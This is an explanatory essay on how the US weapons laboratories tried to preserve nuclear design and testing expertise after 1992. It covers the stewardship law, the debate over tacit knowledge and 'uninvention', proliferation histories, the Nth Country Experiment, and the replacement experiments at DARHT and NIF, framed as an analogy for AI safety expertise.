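# How US Weapons Laboratories Preserved Nuclear Expertise After Testing Ended, and Whether AI Safety Expertise Could Be Preserved the Same Way

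## What did the weapons laboratories stand to lose when nuclear testing ended in 1992?

Stockpile stewardship is the US program for maintaining and vouching for the country's nuclear warheads without exploding any of them. It relies on laboratory experiments, computer simulation and regular inspection of the weapons. Congress ordered the Department of Energy (DOE) to create the program in 1993, a year after the last US nuclear explosive test, meaning a detonation that releases nuclear energy. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a DOE agency, runs it today. Congress wanted to preserve the skills that testing had produced after the government stopped testing. People asking how to preserve AI safety expertise, meaning the skill to find, measure and reduce dangerous capabilities and unwanted behavior in AI systems, face a similar problem.

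Three laboratories do most of the scientific work on US nuclear weapons. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore, in California, design the weapons and have competed with each other for decades. Sandia engineers the non-nuclear parts. Contractors run all three for the government as federally funded research and development centers, which serve long-term public needs.

During the Cold War the weapons laboratories were at the center of a large industry. Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl (2016), in *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship*, count about 70,000 warheads of more than 70 types and more than 100,000 skilled workers in nine states. The Department of Energy (2015) puts the peak workforce at more than a quarter of a million. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) gives the official number of nuclear explosive tests as 1,054, including 928 at the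 Nevada site. At the height of the Cold War the country exploded about one warhead a week.

### What a test did for the laboratories

Before 1992 the laboratories would design a weapon, explode it, study the result and apply the lessons to the next design. According to the Energy Department, most tests explored design concepts, physics, and engineering details such as safety and the effects of radiation, so only a minority could have been spot checks on warheads already in service. When testing ended, the laboratories therefore lost mainly a way to develop weapons and, to a much lesser extent, a way to inspect them.

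A nuclear test showed whether a device performed as its designers had predicted. It also trained the designers. Reis and colleagues call the tests "final exams" for the scientists and engineers as well as for the warheads. Someone who had worked on a dozen tests had compared a dozen predictions with measurements, and had learned which of their own hunches to distrust. People can learn the physics from a textbook, but it is less clear that they can learn that kind of self-knowledge from one. It is a large part of what people in this field mean by tacit knowledge (skill that people gain by doing and hand on in person).

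Tests also settled disputes, though the evidence for this is more indirect and comes mostly from what people said after testing stopped. Victor Reis, the official who led the design of stockpile stewardship, told Spivey (2020), in *The architect of stockpile stewardship*, that the government had created the laboratories to compete over who would design the next weapon. A test could help settle that competition because its yield did not depend on either laboratory's reputation or on how well anyone argued. It could also satisfy a general who had no means of checking the calculations himself. The military was used to this kind of proof. Reis recalled that when he explained the new policy to the Defense Department, the response was, "We always test our airplanes before we fly them!"

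### From the last test to the stewardship law

The pressure to stop testing came from outside the laboratories. The Soviet Union had begun a test moratorium in October 1990, and France followed in April 1992. With the Cold War over, the need for improved warheads had fallen (Congressional Research Service, 2002). The House of Representatives put a one-year moratorium into the bill that funded the Energy Department. In the Senate, 53 members had cosponsored a bill for an immediate pause, according to the majority leader, George Mitchell.

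In the Senate debate of August 3, 1992, printed in the Congressional Record, both sides cited the weapons laboratories. Senator Johnston of Louisiana read aloud a Livermore paper that argued for more tests. Livermore warned that most of the warheads the country planned to keep would lack the best available protection against accidents, and that adding this protection required nuclear testing. Johnston also put into the record descriptions of 32 accidents involving US nuclear weapons, none of which had produced even a partial nuclear detonation.

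Senator Exon of Nebraska, who chaired the subcommittee on strategic forces, agreed that some safety improvements deserved tests. But he thought that after more than 820 detonations the country had "no compelling need to test for warhead reliability extensively," where reliability means confidence that a warhead will work as intended. He added that laboratory experts had told senators that 10 to 15 safety tests would be more than enough. Johnston and Exon disagreed about policy, but both had to rely on the people whose work was at stake to judge the technical question.

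Their colleagues settled on a compromise, the Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment. Congress finished the bill in September 1992, the month of the last US test, and the amendment became section 507 of the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 102-377* (1992). It had three parts:

- No underground tests from September 30, 1992 until July 1, 1993.
- After that, up to 15 tests through September 1996 and no more than five in any reporting period, chiefly to prove new safety features. The President could use one test in each period to check reliability, if he certified that it was vital and Congress did not object.
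- No tests at all after September 30, 1996, unless a foreign state tested after that date, in which case the prohibition would end.

The amendment therefore began as a pause to be followed by a modest program of tests. By Exon's account, the administration had planned six tests a year, only one more than the amendment's cap of five. President George H. W. Bush still disliked it. In his *Statement on Signing the Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, 1993* (1992), he called the section "highly objectionable" and said that the country had to keep conducting a minimal number of tests whatever other countries did. He promised to seek new legislation, but he lost the election a month later.

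Bill Clinton, his successor, never used the 15 tests. In *The President's Radio Address* of July 3, Clinton (1993) extended the moratorium through at least September 1994, as long as no other nation tested. He said that the existing weapons were safe and reliable, but conceded that further tests could bring some improvements in safety and reliability and help the country prepare for a permanent ban. He judged that the harm would outweigh these benefits, because US tests would lead other countries to resume theirs and would undercut the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. He also told the Energy Department to maintain a capability to resume testing, and promised to explore "other means" of keeping confidence in the arsenal.

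China broke Clinton's condition within about three months by conducting an underground test at its Lop Nur site. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on Nuclear Testing by China* (1993), dated October 5, records that Clinton directed the department to put the country in a position to test the following year, but no US test followed.

Congress gave the "other means" a legal basis on November 30, 1993, in *Public Law 103-160* (1993), the defense authorization act for fiscal 1994. Section 3138 required the Secretary of Energy to set up a stewardship program to preserve the country's "core intellectual and technical competencies" in nuclear weapons. Congress listed these competencies as weapons design, system integration, manufacturing, security, use control (measures that keep anyone from setting off a weapon without authority), reliability assessment and certification. The program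 was to include more advanced computing, more experiments above ground, and new facilities for those experiments, such as the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser at Livermore.

The act set aside $157.4 million for the stewardship program and, under section 3137, $211.3 million to maintain the Nevada site and the technical capability to resume underground testing. These figures are only roughly comparable, since a separate section gave $188.4 million to fusion research that also served stewardship. Even so, Congress was spending heavily to keep testing possible while the laboratories looked for a replacement. The act also limited what designers could work on. Section 3136 barred research that could lead to production of a new low-yield weapon, defined as one of less than five kilotons, although the laboratories could still modify existing weapons to address safety and reliability concerns.

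### Four things at risk

The events of 1992 and 1993 threatened four different things: design judgment, the ability to manufacture weapons, the ability to test again, and outsiders' trust in the experts. They depended on different people and needed different remedies.

**Design judgment** is the ability to predict how a weapon will behave and to recognize when a small change or defect matters. The moratorium threatened it gradually and in a way that was hard to see. In October 1992, the people who had designed and tested the existing warheads still worked at the laboratories, but they would retire, and their successors would never check their own predictions against a nuclear test. Reis and colleagues write that in 1993 the planners of stockpile stewardship estimated they had only ten years to build the computing power that would stand in for tests, partly because the few remaining experts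 with experience of underground testing were close to retirement. Confidence was also likely to fade more slowly than competence, since a designer who no longer sees predictions fail has less reason to doubt them.

**The ability to manufacture** was in trouble for reasons that had little to do with the moratorium. Bush had halted production of all nuclear weapons in 1992, and the government had closed Rocky Flats, the Colorado plant that made the plutonium cores, called pits, of a warhead's first stage. Because the United States stopped building and testing warheads at nearly the same time, each loss made the other worse. If a part aged badly, the laboratories could not order a new one from the plant that had made the original. If they remade it elsewhere by a slightly different process, they could no longer test it in a nuclear explosion to find out whether the difference mattered. This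 is why the program includes production. *Stockpile Stewardship*, a short history by Los Alamos National Laboratory, lists it as one of three main elements, along with science and the surveillance of aging parts.

**The ability to test again** depends on the Nevada site and on people who know how to prepare, instrument and contain an underground explosion. It is the only one of the four for which the government set a measurable standard. A 1993 Clinton directive required the country to be able to test within 24 to 36 months of a presidential decision, and the Congressional Research Service reports that this remains the goal. The service also cites a 2012 National Academies finding that environmental, health and safety rules affect how soon a test could take place more than the technical work of restoring equipment does.

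India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested since 1996, which met the condition for ending the Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment's prohibition on US testing. Since then the moratorium has been voluntary, and a president can end it. In 2025 Donald Trump ordered testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Even specialists such as Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, were unsure whether he meant nuclear explosions. But the underground experiment that NNSA (2026) announced in Nevada on September 30 used only chemical explosives.

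**Outsiders' trust in the experts** differs from the other three because the laboratories could not preserve it by their own efforts. Presidents, generals and senators had to grant it, and so did foreign governments, since a deterrent works only if adversaries believe in it. The laboratories had traditionally opposed a test ban, as Reis told Spivey, and Livermore had just argued to the Senate that safety required more tests. Now they had to certify weapons without testing them. If they reported that all was well, skeptics could suspect them of pleasing the President or protecting the new program's budget, and if they reported a problem that only a test could solve, skeptics could say that they had always wanted to test. Testing had spared them most of this suspicion because nobody needed to take their word that the weapons worked.

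Section 3138 dealt with trust only indirectly, by requiring the President to report each year any concerns about the weapons raised by inspections or by the laboratories' calculations and experiments, and to say what he would do about them. Reis went further, suggesting to General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that he look the laboratory directors in the eye and ask whether they could maintain the stockpile without testing. Shalikashvili did so, and then said that someone should ask them every year as the weapons aged. This yearly question became the annual assessment.

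In October 1999, the Senate considered the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would have made the end of testing permanent. Brent Scowcroft, Henry Kissinger and John Deutch wrote to the Foreign Relations Committee that "the scientific case simply has not been made" for maintaining the arsenal over the long term without tests. Scowcroft had been Bush's national security adviser during the fight over the moratorium. They supported the stewardship program as science and did not accuse the laboratories of having lost their skills, but they argued that the program was too immature for anyone to judge whether it could replace testing. The Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48.

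## Can weapons knowledge be written down, or does it live only in people?

If the reports, drawings and computer programs of the designers who had learned through nuclear testing contained everything important, the laboratories could store them for a later generation to read after those designers retired. But if much of the designers' knowledge existed only as personal skill, the country could keep every document and still lose the ability to design or judge a weapon.

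The best-known argument that weapons knowledge lives in people comes from two sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995). In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, they claimed that if design stops and nobody teaches new designers, then "in an important (though qualified) sense nuclear weapons will have been uninvented." A country that later wanted them back would have to do something closer to reinventing them than to copying them. MacKenzie (1996) reprinted the article almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines*.

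### The argument for uninvention

The two sociologists begin by separating explicit from tacit knowledge. People can put explicit knowledge into words or symbols, so they can store it, copy it and send it to strangers in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge is what people know but have not fully put into words, and perhaps cannot. Most people can ride a bicycle, for example, but few could explain how. Parents teach a child to ride by showing the child what to do and letting them practice, rather than by giving them written instructions.

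Short of a social catastrophe, a society will not lose explicit knowledge that many people have copied and stored, but it can lose tacit knowledge quite easily, because skills fade without practice and die out when the last practitioners have no students. A later generation may recover a lost skill, but only by working it out again, which may be as hard as it was the first time. It may also be unable to tell whether it has succeeded. Some archaeologists believe they have relearned the Stone Age art of shaping flint, but they have only limited means of checking whether their methods match the original ones.

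MacKenzie and Spinardi then applied this to weapons. Half a century of publication had put much of the explicit knowledge permanently into the public domain. If explicit knowledge were all a country needed, nobody could ever uninvent the bomb. A group of prominent American scholars took this view and compared the discovery of nuclear weapons to the discovery of fire. But if designing and making a weapon also takes tacit knowledge, a break of perhaps two generations might erase that knowledge, and the surviving diagrams and hardware would not be enough to recover it.

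The two sociologists took no position on whether such a break was likely or desirable. Some writers on disarmament would welcome it. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, lists the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse. Congress had ordered the weapons laboratories to prevent that erosion.

The more worrying possibility for the laboratories was what MacKenzie and Spinardi called an accidental uninvention, which they thought "quite plausible." A country could keep its warheads and still unintentionally lose much of the tacit knowledge behind them. Without tests to check designers' judgment, the laboratories would have to rely much more on explicit knowledge, especially computer simulation, which worried many designers at the time.

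### What the designers said

All of this depends on how much tacit knowledge weapons work involves. To find out, MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current or retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories, including designers and specialists in the computer modeling of nuclear explosions. Neither sociologist had a security clearance, and they asked about the design process rather than the details of particular weapons.

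The designers described judgment as a feel for what will work, which parts of a computer model to trust, and how much it matters when a weapon ages or a factory makes a part slightly differently. They needed judgment because their models were incomplete. A typical American design program had between 100,000 and a million lines, but one interviewee said such programs explained 95 percent of the physical phenomena at best and sometimes only 50 percent. Sometimes a program gave the right yield and nobody knew why. Tests "almost never hit the predicted numbers exactly," and designers thought a prediction "pretty good" if the measured yield came within 25 percent of it.

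A new designer, even one with the right background in physics, needed "five years to become useful" and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee had tried to shorten the process by writing a classified textbook of weapons design. He gave up, saying, "It's too dynamic."

Few people had this training. One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the country in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976, and another put the late-1980s figure at about seventy. Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing* (2005) describes James Mercer-Smith, a designer of thermonuclear weapons (hydrogen bombs) at Los Alamos, as something of a rarity in the United States. If training takes ten years and the teachers are about to retire, a laboratory that waits for a shortage before recruiting will start too late.

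Judgment belonged to groups as well as to individuals. Younger designers took their simulations to senior colleagues who had been through tests, and many people reviewed each design before it went into production. One designer told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who studied Livermore, that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached the test schedule, and that he had seen men in tears over how their proposals were received. Much of the skill lay in knowing how to criticize someone else's work, so keeping one or two brilliant designers would not have preserved the laboratories' expertise.

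Manufacturing raised similar problems. Factory workers filled gaps in the specifications from their own experience, and one source told MacKenzie and Spinardi that "documentation has never been sufficiently exact to ensure replication." When a part arrived with a nick or scratch, somebody had to decide whether it mattered. In the late 1980s, Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 requests a month for such decisions on each weapon system. Each decision is easy to record, but it is much harder to write a rule that would let an outsider make the next one. The laboratories had the same difficulty in the 2000s, when they tried to remake a material code-named Fogbank.

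This testimony may be self-serving, as MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves noted. Many designers opposed a test ban, and the claim that documents can never replace designers suits people who fear for their jobs. However, the minority in the laboratories who favored a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the computer specialists, who had some interest in saying that their programs were enough. Spinardi (1998) later observed in *Nuclear Weapons Experts* that people can always dispute what such knowledge contains and how much it matters, and that they tend to take the side that suits their interests. Outsiders have little hope of settling the question because only designers can say how much of their skill is missing from the documents.

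I find a second limitation more serious.

Nearly all the interviewees had worked on advanced weapons, whose compact, efficient designs leave little room for error. One source told the two sociologists that much of the physics of bigger, cruder bombs is "quite forgiving," so the interviews cannot show how much judgment a simple weapon needs.

### Countries that tried to copy a bomb

The spread of nuclear weapons offers evidence that does not rely on designers' own accounts. If drawings and reports were enough, a country that had them should have built a weapon much faster than the people who started from nothing.

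The people who built the first atomic bomb had underestimated the job. Before Los Alamos opened, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised a friend not to join, saying the bomb would be easy to build once the nuclear material was available. The first plan called for 43 people, including five secretaries, but less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. MacKenzie and Spinardi, summarizing their argument in The Independent, wrote that technological skill had turned out to matter as much as nuclear physics.

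Later programs had a good deal of help, but it saved them less time than one might expect:

| Country | Work began | First test | What it had from earlier programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | Nothing |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | A detailed description of the American bomb, from a spy |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | More than 20 veterans of Los Alamos and a manual they wrote from memory |
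| France | 1955 | 1960 | No known design help |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | Soviet training and equipment, and some shredded papers |

The Soviet case comes closest to testing whether documents alone are enough. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a diagram and a description of the first American design, and the Soviet team decided to copy it. Yuli Khariton, who led the work, asked for 70 people, and officials asked why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number. According to Khariton, the material from Fuchs "did not lessen substantially the volume of experimental work."

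Britain struggled even though it had people as well as documents. In 1944 its planners expected an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952 the program had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons. The British team had meant to reproduce the American bomb exactly but eventually changed the design. Its members knew what the finished bomb should be like, but that did not tell them how to make it.

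US officials alleged that China had given Pakistan a complete design for a bomb China had already tested, and that Pakistan still needed several years to master part of it. One official reportedly said that a "cookbook design doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try." Iraq bought much of its equipment from Western companies and collected the published literature, but by 1991, after some fifteen years, it still had no weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi mainly blame a "lack of skilled personnel," though Israel had also bombed an important reactor in 1981.

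Even at Livermore, the second American laboratory, the first two tests, in 1953, were failures. Its staff could read everything Los Alamos had written, but relations between the two laboratories were tense and face-to-face help was hard to get. Here too there is another explanation, since Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos's designs.

These histories show that drawings did not spare anyone much work, but not how much of that work was recovering tacit knowledge. Every country in the table also had to produce its own nuclear material, which is slow and expensive, and Britain gave its program fewer resources than the United States had. Some of what the newcomers lacked may have been ordinary explicit knowledge from metallurgy or engineering. Every overseas program's first test also seems to have succeeded, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that bomb-making is a local craft that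 only experienced practitioners can pass on. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede most of this, and they decline to estimate from the histories how long a bomb takes to build.

They also list three reasons why a country would not start from zero even after a long break. Everyone would still know that a bomb is possible, which the first designers did not. Civilian nuclear power and conventional explosives work would preserve some of the relevant skills. And a crude weapon might need far less skill than past programs did, since they all aimed for something better.

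### The Nth Country Experiment

Livermore had already run the Nth Country Experiment, which bears on whether a crude weapon is possible. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified US documents, has released records of it. The name came from officials' worry, after France became the fourth nuclear power in 1960, about how many more countries could follow without access to secrets.

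In the spring of 1964 the laboratory assigned two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield from published sources alone. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The physicists could use the laboratory's computers for unclassified work, but they had to avoid all contact with classified information. They also had to communicate with the supervising committee in writing, because the managers feared that an experienced designer might give something away through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions." The managers evidently thought that experts pass on knowledge unintentionally and without words.

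Livermore expected the experiment to take one year. Dobson and Selden completed their final draft in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, and a hypothetical test followed in April 1967. They then toured government agencies to present their work. They did not learn whether the design would have worked until after the last presentation, at Livermore. James Frank, a veteran designer who had edited the project's report, told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang," of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

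This result is strong evidence against a simple version of the uninvention thesis. Three people who had never designed a weapon produced a credible design without a teacher. If every American designer had retired in 1992 and left no students, a later group of good physicists could probably have done the same.

But Dobson and his colleagues already knew that a bomb could work, and they had twenty years of published research on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors. When someone asked at a briefing whether any three physicists could have succeeded, Frank suggested that they could not, and noted that these three were in the top quartile of American physics PhDs.

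Nobody built the device, either. The experimenters assumed that their imaginary country had laboratories, factories and several hundred workers to manufacture it. The Soviet and British programs had most of their trouble with manufacturing, and Frank himself doubted that documents could get a country through it. He told officials that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would find it much harder to transfer understanding.

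The experiment also did not show whether the laboratories could maintain the US stockpile without testing, which was what they most needed to know after 1992. Dobson and Selden believed that their own design was credible without a test, but wrote that they saw "no way to design a credible thermonuclear explosive without testing." The warheads in the stockpile are thermonuclear. The laboratories must also decide every year whether aging weapons, made by people who have since left, will still work. Dobson and Selden worked on a single new design and never had to judge an old weapon or a replacement part. The person who evaluated their design relied on experience from the testing era.

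### What the tests did for the community

Gusterson, an anthropologist, arrived in Livermore as a graduate student in 1987, as he recalls in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?*, and kept studying weapons scientists after testing ended. Gusterson (2005) divides their history into "charismatic," "routine" and, since the end of testing, "virtual" periods. Training grew longer and more formal over these periods. When testing stopped, many older scientists retired, and those who stayed used simulated tests to try to teach newcomers how to maintain weapons that could no longer be exploded.

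On this account, each generation of weapons scientists learned something different from what its teachers had learned, so a laboratory does not simply hand its knowledge down intact or lose it. The designers of the 1980s could not have repeated the improvised work of 1945 in the same way, and no one thought them incompetent for it. The test for newer experts is whether they can answer the government's current questions, most of which concern the care of old weapons.

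Laura McNamara replied to MacKenzie and Spinardi more directly in *Representing Time* (2002). Her doctoral dissertation, *Ways of Knowing About Weapons* (2001), was about Los Alamos at the end of the Cold War. She thought the fate of tacit knowledge there depended on a cycle of work in which a team designed a device, built it and exploded it in Nevada. A cycle could take from six months to five years, and several overlapped at any time. Novices learned by taking part, senior people proved they were still competent, and specialists from different fields kept working together.

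The cycle also produced confidence. The laboratories tried new things instead of exploding the same warhead repeatedly to collect statistics on it, and each success confirmed that they understood weapons well enough to go a little beyond what they had done before.

If McNamara is right, keeping the experts on the payroll would not have been enough. Designers with no designs to test would have had less to teach each year, and their students would have had no way to earn anyone's trust. During the Cold War, the laboratories replaced warheads so regularly that the average age of the stockpile never exceeded 15 years, and people could think in terms of renewal. McNamara found that after 1992, people at Los Alamos talked about aging and decay instead. But she did not conclude that the knowledge was bound to vanish, since the staff were looking for other ways to judge weapons, and a different cycle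 of work might renew their skills if it tested them seriously enough.

### Recording what the designers knew

The laboratories tried to record what their veterans knew. In a review in Foreign Policy In Focus, the anthropologist Joseph Masco is quoted describing the early stewardship program as an attempt to put both the bombs and the bomb makers' knowledge into a "deep freeze at 1992 levels," ready for a future emergency. He adds that Los Alamos could not stop time completely, because people and machines kept aging.

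Individuals did some of the recording. Bill Ogle, an insider in the testing program, interviewed more than 70 political, technical and operational people involved in the events he wrote about, and collected many original documents. Los Alamos keeps the material in its archives. Nobody could assemble it again, because many of the original sources are no longer available.

Outside the laboratories, the American Institute of Physics records interviews for its historical library. *Interview of George Miller* (Zierler, 2020) covers the life and career of a former Livermore director, and *Interview of Thomas Ramos* (Zierler, 2021) is with a Livermore physicist who was writing an unclassified history of the weapons program. The institute warns readers that memories change with later experience and with people's feelings about an event.

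Interviews of this kind can save the history of a decision, including who objected and what the alternatives were. This is useful because written specifications rarely explain why an engineer chose one material over another. But an interviewer can record only what the expert can put into words, and the designer who abandoned his textbook had presumably tried harder than most to do so. A retiring designer also cannot comment on a defect that inspectors will first notice twenty years later.

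Secrecy makes the records even less useful. People with clearances can speak freely only to each other, and public interviews have to leave out the most important technical details. In an extreme case, almost sixty years after the Nth Country experiment, government reviewers still withheld its main conclusions and even the list of published sources that the physicists had read.

Los Alamos now treats written records and personal teaching as complementary. A magazine issue about knowledge (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026) describes preserving old material, but also stresses mentorship and deliberately passing on lessons that are not in manuals or databases.

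Of all weapons knowledge, test data survive best on paper, and they became one of the foundations of stewardship. Designers had always refused to use a new computer program until it could reproduce the results of earlier tests. Their successors can apply the same check, but they first have to find the records. Gusterson noted that some of the old data sat in filing cabinets.

Even complete test data cannot always show which model of a weapon is better. One of MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees explained that most measurements captured the combined result of everything that happened in an explosion, because instruments placed inside the weapon would have stopped it from working. Several models could therefore match the same test, and some of them might be badly wrong under other conditions. During the testing era, designers could plan another explosion to find out which model was better.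 Their successors can check the models against the old results, but those results can't distinguish between models that both fit.

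## What replaced the nuclear test?

When two models of a weapon both match the old test results, scientists can choose between them only by measuring something new. After 1992 the laboratories could no longer get such measurements by exploding a weapon. Instead they divided the explosion into stages, found an experiment for each stage they could still study, and used computer simulation to combine the stages.

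### The plan of 1993

Victor Reis, then the assistant secretary of energy for defense programs, chaired the team that drew up this approach. It had two members from each weapons laboratory: John Immele and John Browne from Los Alamos, George Miller and Dick Fortner from Livermore, and Roger Hagengruber and Gerry Yonas from Sandia. They assumed that within 20 years the country would have between 1,500 and 5,000 nuclear weapons, down from about 11,000, and that the types would be similar to the existing ones, so the laboratories would mostly be looking after old designs.

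According to Reis and colleagues, the team wanted the laboratories to understand a nuclear explosion well enough to find, explain and correct any fault that developed as a weapon aged. In case this plan was not enough, the team also wanted the laboratories to be able to tell the president whether the country needed to test again, and to carry out the test if it did.

Understanding a weapon this well was harder than testing one. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *How the U.S. Maintains Its Nuclear Arsenal*, a former chief scientist of the NNSA explains that a test showed whether a device worked but gave little information about how or why. The laboratories also exploded specially instrumented devices rather than the exact weapons in service, and they usually planned tests to succeed, so they rarely learned where failure would begin. The writer argues against a return to testing and once helped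 lead the program that replaced it, but the designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed had made a similar complaint about how little they could learn from a test.

The team proposed one major new project for each laboratory, each a much larger version of work already under way there. Los Alamos would get DARHT, the Dual-Axis Radiographic Hydrodynamic Test facility, which takes X-ray images of mock implosions. Livermore would get the National Ignition Facility (NIF), and Sandia would get a complex for making microelectronics. Each laboratory would also have its own high-performance computer, and the whole plan would cost about as much per year as testing had. Giving each of the three rival laboratories a project probably made the plan easier for them to accept.

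Sandia's project dealt with the parts of a warhead that have to keep working in intense radiation. Sandia and Intel developed a chip called Permafrost for a refurbished Navy warhead, and Sandia's new complex produced about 3,000 of them. Sandia also has accelerators that produce bursts of X-rays and gamma rays, which simulate some of the conditions near a nuclear explosion.

The other projects dealt with the explosion itself. A thermonuclear weapon has two stages. In the first, called the primary, chemical explosives crush the plutonium pit until a chain reaction starts. In most designs a small amount of fusion fuel inside the pit then boosts the reaction. X-rays from the primary fill a heavy case and set off the second stage, called the secondary. No single experiment covers all of this:

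| Substitute | What it reproduces | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| DARHT | The implosion of a primary at full size | Plutonium, and every nuclear reaction |
| Subcritical experiments | The behavior of real plutonium under explosive shock | The full amount of plutonium, and the chain reaction |
| NIF | Fusion, and matter at extreme temperature and pressure | The size and shape of a weapon, and the primary that drives it |
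| Simulation | The whole sequence | Any physics that its programmers have left out or got wrong |

### Two ways to study an implosion

In a DARHT experiment, Los Alamos builds a full-size mock primary, replacing the plutonium with a metal that cannot sustain a chain reaction. Chemical explosives crush the metal as they would crush the plutonium in a real weapon. Electron accelerators generate X-rays powerful enough to pass through the metal, and detectors record its shape from two directions so that scientists can see whether it is collapsing evenly. The laboratory did not have the second beam until 2008, fifteen years after the plan.

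Before each experiment, the designers can predict what the images will show. If a prediction is wrong, the fault may lie in the computer program, the materials data, the construction of the device, or the designers' own judgment. Reis and colleagues write that DARHT and the Nevada experiments measure implosions far more precisely than instruments could during the testing era. Designers at Los Alamos can therefore observe the early part of the explosion better than Cold War designers could, but they cannot observe what would follow.

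The substitute metal also does not behave exactly like plutonium, so the laboratories study real plutonium in subcritical experiments underground in Nevada. They shock the metal with chemical explosives but use too little plutonium to start a self-sustaining chain reaction. The first took place in 1997, two years after President Clinton announced that the United States would support a "zero yield" treaty, which would forbid even the smallest nuclear explosion.

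DARHT experiments use full-size mock pits made of a substitute metal, while the Nevada experiments use plutonium in smaller amounts. The laboratories cannot crush a full-size plutonium pit the way a weapon does, because that would cause a nuclear explosion. They have to calculate what would happen in such a pit from these two kinds of partial evidence.

Subcritical experiments also help preserve the ability to conduct nuclear tests. Crews have to handle plutonium underground, place instruments that will survive for only an instant, and collect the data on the first attempt. The Department of Energy says this exercises many of the skills a return to nuclear testing would require, but crews get no practice containing a nuclear explosion.

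### The laser that took 13 years to ignite

DARHT and the Nevada experiments both stop before the weapon releases its nuclear energy. According to the Department of Energy's *FY 2011 Congressional Budget*, virtually all of that energy comes while the material is extremely hot and compressed, a state called "high energy density." NIF is the laboratories' main way of studying matter in this state, along with the Z machine at Sandia and the Omega laser at the University of Rochester.

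NIF is about the size of three football fields. It aims 192 laser beams into a small metal can called a hohlraum, whose walls heat up and give off X-rays. The X-rays blast away the outside of a capsule about two millimeters wide, which drives the rest of the capsule inward and squeezes the fuel inside. The fuel is deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, and when it is hot and dense enough its atoms fuse and release energy.

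This indirect method wastes most of the laser's energy. *On modeling energetic electrons in laser fusion plasmas* (2026) gives Livermore's estimate that only 10 to 15 percent reaches the capsule. Lasers aimed straight at the capsule might deliver nearly all of their energy, although some researchers doubt this would work. The paper adds that the sponsors of stockpile stewardship insist on the indirect method because it comes closest to what happens in a weapon, where X-rays from the primary compress the secondary.

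Ignition, as the National Academies defined it in an early review of the project, means getting more energy out of the fusion than the laser delivers to the target. John Nuckolls, a Livermore physicist who later became its director, had proposed using lasers for this in the 1960s. At a Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026) event, the current director, Kim Budil, said that he expected to need about 1,000 joules of laser energy. NIF needed about two million. The Energy Department had expected to build the facility sooner and for less money too:

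| Estimate | Total cost | Completion | First ignition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan, 1995 | $2.1 billion | 2002 | 2003 |
| Energy Department, 2000 | $3.3 billion | 2008 | 2010 |
| Congress's auditors, 2000 | $3.9 billion | 2008 | 2010 |
| What happened | $3.5 billion | 2009 | December 2022 |

The cost figures are not strictly comparable, because the Energy Department and the General Accounting Office (GAO) disagreed about which supporting research to count. GAO's *National Ignition Facility* (2000) blamed poor management at Livermore and weak oversight by the department. The project manager had little experience of large projects and did not control the laser research the project depended on. Livermore's former laser director kept assuring Congress and the department that all was well while his staff briefed him on serious problems. The department learned of the growing costs more than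 six months after people inside the laboratory had documented them.

Engineers also had to make lenses that could survive NIF's beams, and in 2000 they still did not know how. The energy secretary decided to pay for the overruns out of the existing weapons budget. GAO pointed out that he had not determined how this would affect the rest of the program.

After completing NIF, Livermore spent more than three years trying to reach ignition, but the campaign ended in September 2012 without success. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* recorded in 2010 that the campaign's cost had risen from $1.6 billion to over $2 billion. In May 2016 the NNSA concluded that NIF might never reach ignition in its existing form, the American Institute of Physics reported.

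The simulations had failed too. When the Energy Department planned NIF, the best computer programs suggested that a laser of this size could ignite a capsule. By 2016, scientists using better instruments and full three-dimensional simulations had learned that small flaws distorted the implosion much more than anyone had expected. Even the plastic membrane that held the capsule in place, which was 110 nanometers thick, or about a thousandth the width of a human hair, could disturb the implosion.

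When Reis and colleagues published their account that same year, it was still uncertain whether NIF would ever achieve ignition. A shot in August 2021 came close. On December 5, 2022, the laser delivered 2.05 megajoules (MJ, or millions of joules) to the hohlraum and the fusion released about 3.15 MJ, according to Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility surpasses long awaited fusion milestone*. Eight days later, the Department of Energy's *DOE National Laboratory Makes History by Achieving Fusion Ignition* (2022) announced the result as an advance for both clean power and weapons stewardship.

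The result was far from useful for generating power. NIF's lasers use about 300 MJ of electricity, according to *Quantum effects in plasmas* (2026). It mattered more for stewardship that Livermore could repeat the result. *Igniting the future*, from the Polish research institute IPPLM, lists seven further ignition shots by April 2025. Three of them used 2.2 MJ of laser energy each but yielded 3.4, 5.2 and 4.1 MJ. Livermore could now ignite capsules repeatedly but could not get the same yield each time.

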